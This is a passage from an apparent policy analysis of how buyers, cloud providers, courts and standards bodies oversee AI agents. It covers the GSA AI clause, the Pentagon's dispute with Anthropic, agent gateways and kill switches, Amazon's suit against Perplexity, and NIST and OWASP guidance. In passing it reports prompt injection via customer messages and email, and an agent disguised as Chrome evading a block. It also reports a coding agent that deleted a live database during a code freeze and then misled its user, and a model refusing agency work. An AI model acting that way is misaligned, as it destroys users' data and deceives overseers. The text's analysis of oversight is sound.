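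### What the US government asks for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden sellers' own license terms, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in March (*AI for Government*, 2026). GSA revised the draft in June, and the final version took effect on October 19.

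The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause is meant to protect government data in systems built on large language models, and that it expressly covers agents. It applies when an agency buys such a system, but not when a contractor only uses one internally. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours and pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service.

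Several other terms are closer to oversight of the agent's behavior. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias and other qualities. It can also stop using the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If a change materially weakens the model's guardrails or worsens its performance, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. JPMorgan's demand for notice before a change is the stronger protection, because an agent could do a lot of damage in a week.

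The clause also limits the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system if the government ends a contract because the vendor failed to perform. The limit is 25 percent of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, that would be $500,000, so if removal cost $1.5 million, taxpayers would bear the other $1 million.

Sellers had considerable influence on these terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA made exceptions for open-source components and mostly removed the reference to those principles. It also narrowed subcontractors' duties, in line with Nvidia's argument that obligations should depend on who handles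 the data, not who built the model. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles 2026) confirms that the final clause included changes that industry groups had requested. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

Some of the changes corrected drafting problems, and the government gained a broader right to suspend a model, so industry did not necessarily capture the clause. But the companies that will have to comply followed the details closely, as Stigler would have expected, and could explain exactly what each sentence would cost them.

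GSA's clause works like a private buyer's contract term, even though a government wrote it. It binds companies that want federal business and gives no one outside the contract a right to enforce it. GSA plans a formal rulemaking, which would make the terms more permanent but would not extend them to other customers. Those customers benefit only if vendors find it easier to sell everyone the same safer product.

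### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, as a buyer of Anthropic's AI, refused the limits the company wanted on its use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

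That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but objected to a vendor having any veto over the military. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

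Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations.

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the first law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government's lawyers had already backed away from the broadest version of that order. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

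On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which concerns the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, but the majority held that the law does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading, a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract can be a supply-chain risk.

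Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The Pentagon's practical concern was that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority called this prospect "deeply sobering". But Anthropic could not have switched Claude off remotely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor into deployed systems, could not see directly how the military used the model and could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. A model can still refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company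 intervening. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military buyer has good reason to test for such refusals and to choose another supplier if it finds them. Both sides in the California case accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

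The designation went beyond choosing another supplier, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in an April court brief published by TechNet (2026). CCIA, which also represents technology companies, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure which terms they can safely enforce. These groups want to protect their members' freedom to set terms, whatever the terms are for. If the ruling stands, though, a developer considering whether to keep a limit on military use will have to weigh the possible loss of other customers.

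On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

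Both agencies wanted the customer, not the vendor, to decide how the product behaves, although their demands seem opposed because GSA's clause requires vendors to report weakened guardrails. That is reasonable for a buyer to want, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights. But customer control protects outsiders only if the buyer cares about them. The people Anthropic's two limits would have protected, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians near a target, had no part in the negotiations.

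### Small buyers and public rules

A small company usually accepts the vendor's standard contract or buys nothing. It can't send auditors, and a vendor won't rewrite a liability cap for a customer paying $200 a month. It does benefit from some of what large buyers demand, since a vendor that builds better logs for JPMorgan may well offer them to everyone to avoid the expense of maintaining two versions of a product. But rights written into JPMorgan's contract, such as early notice of changes, don't extend to other customers. Small banks are in a harder position because they answer to supervisors for their vendors but have little bargaining power. The 2023 guidance lets banks share the work of checking a common supplier, which reduces the cost but doesn't make the supplier agree to anything.

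A public rule would help small buyers most, but each of them has little reason to campaign for one. Large buyers could afford a campaign, but a contract is quicker and protects them without protecting their competitors. The banks fit this pattern because they prefer private network rules on agent payments to a new law. Opet's letter fits it too, since it asked suppliers to change but did not ask Congress to require the changes.

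Large buyers have more reason to seek a public rule when a supplier is too powerful to bargain with. While the EU was debating its Digital Markets Act, for example, associations of large corporate technology users in France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands called for rules to protect them from dominant software and cloud companies. If a few developers supply most agents and refuse to negotiate, similar associations could ask lawmakers to require audit rights or higher liability caps. They would be seeking protection as customers, so a rule built around their contracts might not protect outsiders, such as the small shop whose website went down.

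## Cloud providers and platforms

The owner of that small shop could trace part of the problem, because every visit leaves a network address in the website's records. If the agent ran on a rented computer in a data center, public registers usually show that the address belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider knows which customer was paying for the computer, but it generally has no duty to tell the shop.

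These three companies rent out the computers on which many other firms' agents run. They also sell their own agents, along with tools for monitoring and restricting agents from any maker. Few other companies are as well placed to see what agents do or to stop them. A cloud provider earns more when its customers run more agents, and nervous customers run fewer, so the provider has a good reason to sell safeguards but much less reason to accept a duty toward the shop.

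### How the control tools work

Amazon's main product for AI agents is Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running them on its cloud. A retailer could use it for a customer service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $500.

The agent gets its own identity instead of using an employee's account, so the log can show whether the agent or an employee issued a refund. This solves a problem raised by JPMorgan's rules for suppliers. A separate vault holds the keys to the retailer's other systems and releases them only to agents authorized to use them.

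The retailer can then route all the agent's requests to its order and refund systems through a gateway, which compares each one with rules the retailer has written. One rule might permit this agent to issue refunds of $500 or less. The gateway blocks any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. These checks are ordinary software and don't depend on the model's judgment. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions to refund $5,000, the model may follow them, but the gateway will still block the request.

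AgentCore also logs the agent's steps and runs each session on its own isolated virtual machine. A person or a monitoring program can end a session with a single command. This stops the agent but doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

The retailer can still get the rules wrong. A rule that limits only the size of each refund would allow twenty refunds of $490. The gateway also checks only the requests that go through it, so an agent with open access to the internet could do harm by another route. The retailer can also set the gateway to record violations without blocking them, which is useful for testing but easy to leave on by mistake.

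Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an entry in the directory many companies already use for employees' accounts, and links the agent to a person responsible for it. An administrator can disable the agent's account or limit what it can access. Disabling the account prevents new sign-ins, but an access token the agent already holds can keep working for about an hour unless the service receiving it checks whether access has been revoked.

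A second Microsoft product, Agent 365, lists a company's agents, including those from other vendors, and shows what they are doing. It went on general sale in May 2026 at $15 per user a month, or $1.8 million a year for a company with 10,000 users. Google sells similar identities and permissions for agents on its own cloud.

### Nadella's case for distrusting models

Microsoft's chief executive has publicly argued for buying such controls. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposed that companies treat every advanced model as an insider risk, the term security staff use for an employee who could do damage from within. A model need not be malicious to pose this risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Nobody can yet trace a model's behavior to particular training data or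 settings, which adds to the concern.

Companies already manage powerful employees by checking their identities, limiting their privileges and keeping records. Nadella wants them to do the same with models, using controls that sit outside the model where it can't tamper with them. One model can check another, but a company that relies only on this ends up with "nested black boxes". He also wants an authorized person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and companies to promptly tell the people affected when a system fails.

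This is sound security advice, and the refund example shows why a limit outside the model is useful. It also gives customers a reason to buy Microsoft's agent products, whose main features are identities, permissions and logs. Nadella's advice to avoid depending on one model suits a cloud company that rents out models from many developers, and the advice to separate a model from the software that directs it would weaken developers that sell the two together. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the argument in November at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney, where the audience may well have included buyers.

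Under Nadella's principle of independent checking, no single model should control both a system's behavior and the evidence about that behavior. The principle doesn't address a single supplier controlling both, which is convenient for Microsoft. A company could follow it and still buy the agent, the computers, the controls and the logs from Microsoft. If the agent then harmed someone, Microsoft would hold much of the evidence about its own product.

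The essay also holds the company that uses a model responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the provider has given. It calls for industry standards where existing ones fall short, and Microsoft has staff on committees that write such standards. But the essay does not offer to share the cost when a control fails.

### Who is responsible under the contracts

The providers' standard terms divide responsibility in much the same way. Under Amazon's cloud agreement, customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless Amazon caused it by breaching the agreement. Its terms for AI services add that customers are responsible for decisions and actions based on their use of those services. If an outsider sues Amazon over a customer's activity, the customer generally has to cover the cost.

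Amazon, Microsoft and Google normally cap their liability at about 12 months' fees, and the retailer with the refund agent is probably too small to negotiate a higher limit. The retailer would bear the whole loss if it wrote a bad rule. If the gateway failed to apply a good rule, the retailer might have a claim, but only up to the cap.

Amazon also reserves the right to suspend a customer whose activity poses a security risk to someone else. It could cut off the agent that was overloading the small shop's website. The shop can report the abuse, but it has no contract with Amazon and can't force the company to act.

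The providers have accepted more responsibility when customers were worried enough. In 2023, many companies feared that copyright owners would sue them over AI-generated text and images, so all three providers promised to defend customers against such claims, on certain conditions. None has made a comparably broad promise about what agents do.

### Proposals to make hosts check their customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs under "know your customer" rules. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and network addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

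The identity checks could have helped victims by giving investigators the real name of whoever rented a computer used in an attack. But American customers were exempt, and criminals could have used stolen identities. The reporting duty covered only the training of models, so a provider would not have had to report a customer whose finished agent was breaking into other companies.

Trade groups for hosting and software companies mostly wanted Commerce to narrow the proposal or drop it, arguing that it would be costly and would send foreign customers to foreign hosts. Microsoft had been more favorable to the general idea, proposing in a 2023 policy paper that operators of data centers running the most powerful models should know their customers. Like the safety rules Peltzman described, such checks would favor a company of Microsoft's size over a small host.

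Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the rule's AI reporting requirement. The identity checks relied on an older order from Trump's first term, but Commerce did not complete them either.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a stronger duty on operators of large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train the most expensive models, and to be able to shut those customers' models down. Google opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Most of the dispute was over the bill's duties for developers, so it is weak evidence of how hard the cloud companies would resist a rule for hosts alone.

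The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting company to tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This narrow duty would usually not cover an agent that stole data or took down a shop's website.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon takes a stricter view of responsibility when other companies' agents shop in its store. In November 2024, Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, was placing Amazon orders for users through accounts that Perplexity managed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found that Perplexity's new web browser, Comet, had an agent that shopped from users' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and according to the letter, Perplexity released a version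 within 24 hours that evaded the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems until the case was decided. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had sued a company that kept entering its site after being told to stop. Perplexity appealed, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect.

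On August 4 the appeals court threw out the order. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts they relied on. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its agent sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. The court held that the agent is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses the store.

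The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. Visa's rules raise a similar problem because they also treat the agent's actions as the user's.

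On September 10, the appeals court denied Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

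Muse could test the limits of the August ruling. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in Meta's cloud instead of on the shopper's computer. A court could therefore more easily find that Meta itself was accessing the store.

### Security or protection of a business

Amazon presents the dispute as one about security. In the letter, Kaba cites research showing that a malicious link could make Comet's agent steal a user's data, and complains that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of agents. This argument has some merit, because a store can see thousands of visits by the same agent and spot a pattern that no single shopper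 would notice, but only if the agent identifies itself.

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and sponsored listings have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. Kaba's own letter has almost as much about the damage to Amazon's "carefully curated shopping experience" as about security.

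Amazon's treatment of other shops also weakens its case. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon's own tool, Buy For Me, lets customers buy from other brands. In early 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for such purchases without asking them. Amazon replied that they could opt out, roughly the same option it had requested from Perplexity and Meta.

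The two readings are compatible, but they support different remedies. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of the security problem and place little burden on honest agents. Amazon wants this requirement and also the right to refuse agents that comply with it. It would be easier to believe that security was the main reason if Amazon published safety conditions and admitted any agent that met them, including its competitors' agents. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

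Civil liberties groups worried about the effects beyond shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaigns for digital rights, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Their involvement shows that groups with no stake in selling agents can oppose a safeguard for website owners.

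### What would make hosts accept duties

Cloud companies willingly supply safeguards that customers will pay for, and as platforms they demand that visiting agents identify themselves. They have been much less willing to pay for the harm agents cause or to promise outsiders that they will act on a warning. All three companies also lobby Congress over AI law. Their 2023 copyright promises suggest that they would accept more responsibility if large customers refused to run agents otherwise, but those customers would mostly ask for protection from their own losses.

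Copyright law offers a better model for outsiders. Record companies and film studios, which were few, rich and well organized, pressed for protection against online piracy. Under the law Congress passed in 1998, a hosting company doesn't have to search for violations, but it can generally avoid paying damages for its customers' piracy only if it removes material promptly after a valid complaint from the copyright owner.

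A similar rule for agents could make a host liable if it ignored credible evidence that a customer's agent was harming someone. The small shop could then send Amazon its visitor records and expect an answer. Some complaints would be false or malicious, as some copyright complaints are, and hosts might suspend harmless agents to be safe. To limit this, the law could require the host to slow or pause the agent while the customer responds, and penalize people who knowingly file false reports. Hosts would probably oppose this rule, and the shops it would protect have no group like the film studios to argue for it.

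## Standards bodies

A law requiring hosts to respond to complaints about agents would raise technical questions, such as what an agent's log must contain and how quickly a shutdown must take effect. Legislatures usually leave such details to standards bodies, organizations that publish agreed technical documents. Standards are normally voluntary, and can define a screw thread, describe a test for fire doors or set out how a company should limit an AI agent's access to its systems.

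### Who writes a standard and who pays

Most formal standards come from private associations whose members are national standards bodies. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe and have 34 national bodies as members, according to Euronews (2025). These associations raise money from membership fees, sales of standards and government grants. The experts on their committees usually work without a fee, so their employers bear much of the cost. An engineer who gives one day a week to a committee for three years costs her employer about seven months' salary. A cloud company can justify this because the standard will affect its products, but few consumer associations could afford it.

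A company usually joins a standards committee through its national body. For example, Luxembourg's standards agency offers local "market players" a way to join the European and international AI committees, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Experts draft a text in a working group, the national bodies comment on it, and the committee revises it until no important party has a sustained objection. The national bodies then vote. A minority that can't block a text can still delay it or get it softened.

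A standards body loses almost nothing when an agent wipes a customer's database, so it has little reason of its own to push for oversight. It mostly writes down what its members already want. But a finished standard makes oversight easier for others to demand. A small buyer that couldn't write its own security requirements can cite the standard in one line of a contract, and insurers and legislators can cite it too. They will then tend to demand whatever the standard contains and overlook what it leaves out.

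### NIST's work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a taxpayer-funded US government agency whose staff write much of its guidance, but it can't force companies to follow it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, promotes "industry-led technical standards" and shared protocols so that people will adopt agents with confidence. Its goals are both protective and commercial, and include American dominance in the technology. China has a similar interest in making agents work together. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven Chinese standards for how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools.

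In January, NIST asked the public how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Companies that sell agents therefore had a reason to want guidance. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the more than 80 substantive responses, found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint organization, apparently did too, since its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) thanked NIST for developing voluntary guidelines.

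Some companies recommended what they sell. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted each agent to have its own digital identity, and Splunk, which sells monitoring software, was among those recommending monitoring. Both recommendations are sensible, but standards that adopted them could also create a market for the companies' products.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), asked companies how they identify agents and control their access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, drew on the replies. It advises companies to give agents their own credentials instead of an employee's password, to make those credentials expire quickly and to limit what each one can unlock. It also warns against relying too much on human approval. Adding approval steps can weaken oversight, because people who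 get constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series in October, and NIST plans fuller guidance. NIST is also preparing versions of its main catalog of security controls for both single agents and groups of agents working together. Federal agencies must already use that catalog for their own systems.

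The most detailed text so far came out on October 16, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

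Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident did not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The October text defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that exceed its operator's limits. The definition could cover an unauthorized payment as well as a break-in. It excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, although the victim's loss would be the same.

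The technical advice fits what went wrong in the summer. Developers should let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and keep them from communicating outside intended channels. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors "frequently", and should be able to stop an agent quickly.

The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. The last three practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. None of the most repeated requests in the Technology Policy Institute's review concerned telling outsiders that an agent had harmed them. Commenters had little reason to raise the matter because NIST had asked about security, but the difference suggests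 that the agencies included outsiders more because of the incidents than because of industry's requests.

Those outsiders still can't enforce the practices. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, but that wording gives a retailer whose agent overloads other people's websites little reason to follow them. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed.

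### The European standards for the AI Act

The European standards support the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. In May 2023, while the act was still a draft, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn these requirements into technical standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is drafting standards on subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity.

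Whether these standards apply to an agent depends mainly on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that buys shoes would not. The law requires a high-risk system to keep logs automatically and to let the people overseeing it override its output or stop it. A standard has to make these requirements testable. For instance, if a recruitment agent starts sending rejections to the wrong applicants, a tester needs to know how soon it must stop after someone presses the stop button and whether it must also cancel queued messages.

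CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, but by that spring they expected to need until 2026, according to Euronews. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AI standards group AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the task's complexity, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. The law also contains requirements that no existing international standard covered. Engineers have much more experience measuring whether a machine overheats than whether software threatens someone's fundamental rights.

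In October 2025 the two organizations took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Smaller groups work faster but give everyone else less influence. Smith describes heated disputes about working methods and who could participate among the hundreds of experts involved.

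The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the law and listed it in the EU's official journal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. Companies that would rather not comply gain from a postponement, but Smith's reasons are enough to explain the delay in the standards without assuming that anyone caused it on purpose.

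### OWASP's list and ISO/IEC 42001

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free security guidance. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the ten risks that its more than 100 contributors considered most critical, including hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory and errors that spread from one agent to the next. The security company Cycode's guide, also titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives examples from 2025. In one, a single crafted email extracted company data from Microsoft's Copilot without anyone clicking on it. In another, a coding agent deleted a live database while code changes were forbidden, then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered.

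OWASP released the list in December 2025, while the European drafts were still unfinished. The list suggests ways to reduce each risk, but it isn't a test that an agent can pass or fail. Security companies endorsed it enthusiastically. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) quotes the head of research at one of them, Astrix Security, praising its "remarkably quick turnaround". Companies that sell protection have a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers, and companies that sell agents have one to play them down, so a text that both contribute to may be better than one written by either alone.

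ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and keep improving its procedures. An auditor can certify that staff follow these procedures, without testing how any particular agent behaves. A certified company could therefore still release an agent that deletes databases if its risk assessment had missed the problem. AIUC-1, in contrast, requires tests of the agent itself.

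### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Lawmakers can cite a standard in a statute, as American states did with ASME's boiler code. Texas has taken a milder approach to AI by keeping standards voluntary. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar recognized framework.

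European law more often uses a presumption of compliance. Authorities presume, for example, that a toy made to the EN 71 standards meets the legal safety requirements those standards cover. The manufacturer may use another design, but then has to show that the toy is safe. The AI standards will work the same way once the Commission lists them. Many companies will probably treat them as compulsory, because following a published standard is easier than defending a method of their own.

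Governments also write standards into contracts. US defense contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must follow NIST's requirements for protecting it, and must require the same of subcontractors that handle it. A company can refuse only by giving up the business. Insurers can do something similar by making coverage depend on a standard, as AIUC does with AIUC-1, or by offering better terms to certified firms, as Armilla may do for companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

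A standard can matter in court even if the defendant never agreed to follow it. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a child had been hurt on a school's climbing bars. South Carolina's highest court held that the jury should have heard about national playground safety standards. The district had not adopted them, but they were evidence of the standard of care, the level of precaution expected of a reasonable operator. A company whose agent erased a customer's records might similarly have to explain why it had ignored OWASP's list.

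Following a weak standard is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Who sits on the committees

The more force a standard has, the more it matters who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Another 16 percent came from universities and 9 percent from civil society. In the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), campaigner Bram Vranken complains that large technology companies favor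 "lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules".

These figures show who took part but don't measure whose views prevailed. The study covered only the members it could identify, and the national bodies cast the votes. The European Commission (2025) replied to the group that its own officials follow the discussions closely and that including different interests is a priority. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, whose *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* raises the complaint with the Commission's president.

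Developers hold the records of how their agents fail, which partly supports the usual defense that only vendors know enough to write the standards. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching its own test runs, which no outside expert could have done. But outsiders can judge what level of failure is acceptable. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliable. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that range runs from ten errors a day to one every ten days.

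Vendors also don't always ask for weak rules. Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum both argued that at least one safeguard should operate outside the model and enforce fixed limits whatever the model does. A self-serving standard can be too strict. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that requirements written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers, which is the effect Peltzman described.

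Members with conflicting interests are a better safeguard against bias. Banks and other large buyers can resist a standard that leaves them with the losses from a vendor's mistakes. No company on a committee has the same reason to speak for a stranger whose website an agent takes down. A standards body is rarely held liable for failing to protect such people, although New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable in 1996 to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The association had advised blood banks against a screening test that might have prevented the infection.

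European law tries to make up for the missing interests by recognizing, and partly funding, organizations that represent consumers, workers and the environment. These organizations can attend meetings and comment on drafts but cannot vote on the final text. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) sent representatives to the AI committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help others follow the work, but it notes that drafts are confidential, so ETUC can't simply send them to its members for comment.

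In the United States, anyone could answer NIST's questions about agents without joining a committee. The Technology Policy Institute's review of the responses lists dozens of companies, trade associations and research groups, but no unions or consumer organizations. The review covers only selected responses, so some unions or consumer organizations may have responded without being listed. American unions have put more of their effort into employment contracts and state laws, where having members and votes matters more than having technical staff.

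## Labor unions and the California law on AI firing decisions

Unions already have the dues, lobbyists and membership lists to campaign about AI, which most people harmed by AI agents lack. A union member who is fired also knows about the loss the same day and can't pass it on to someone else through an exclusion or a disclaimer.

Unions can also offer politicians votes, volunteers and campaign money. The California Federation of Labor Unions represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

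A union can also impose private conditions by bargaining with an employer. After the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. That year, Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay for anyone who loses their job to new technology, which compensates them for the loss but doesn't make the technology safer. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and union contracts don't cover the rest. A law can cover everyone, and American unions have helped win safety laws since the nineteenth century.

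### Railroad workers and the 1893 act

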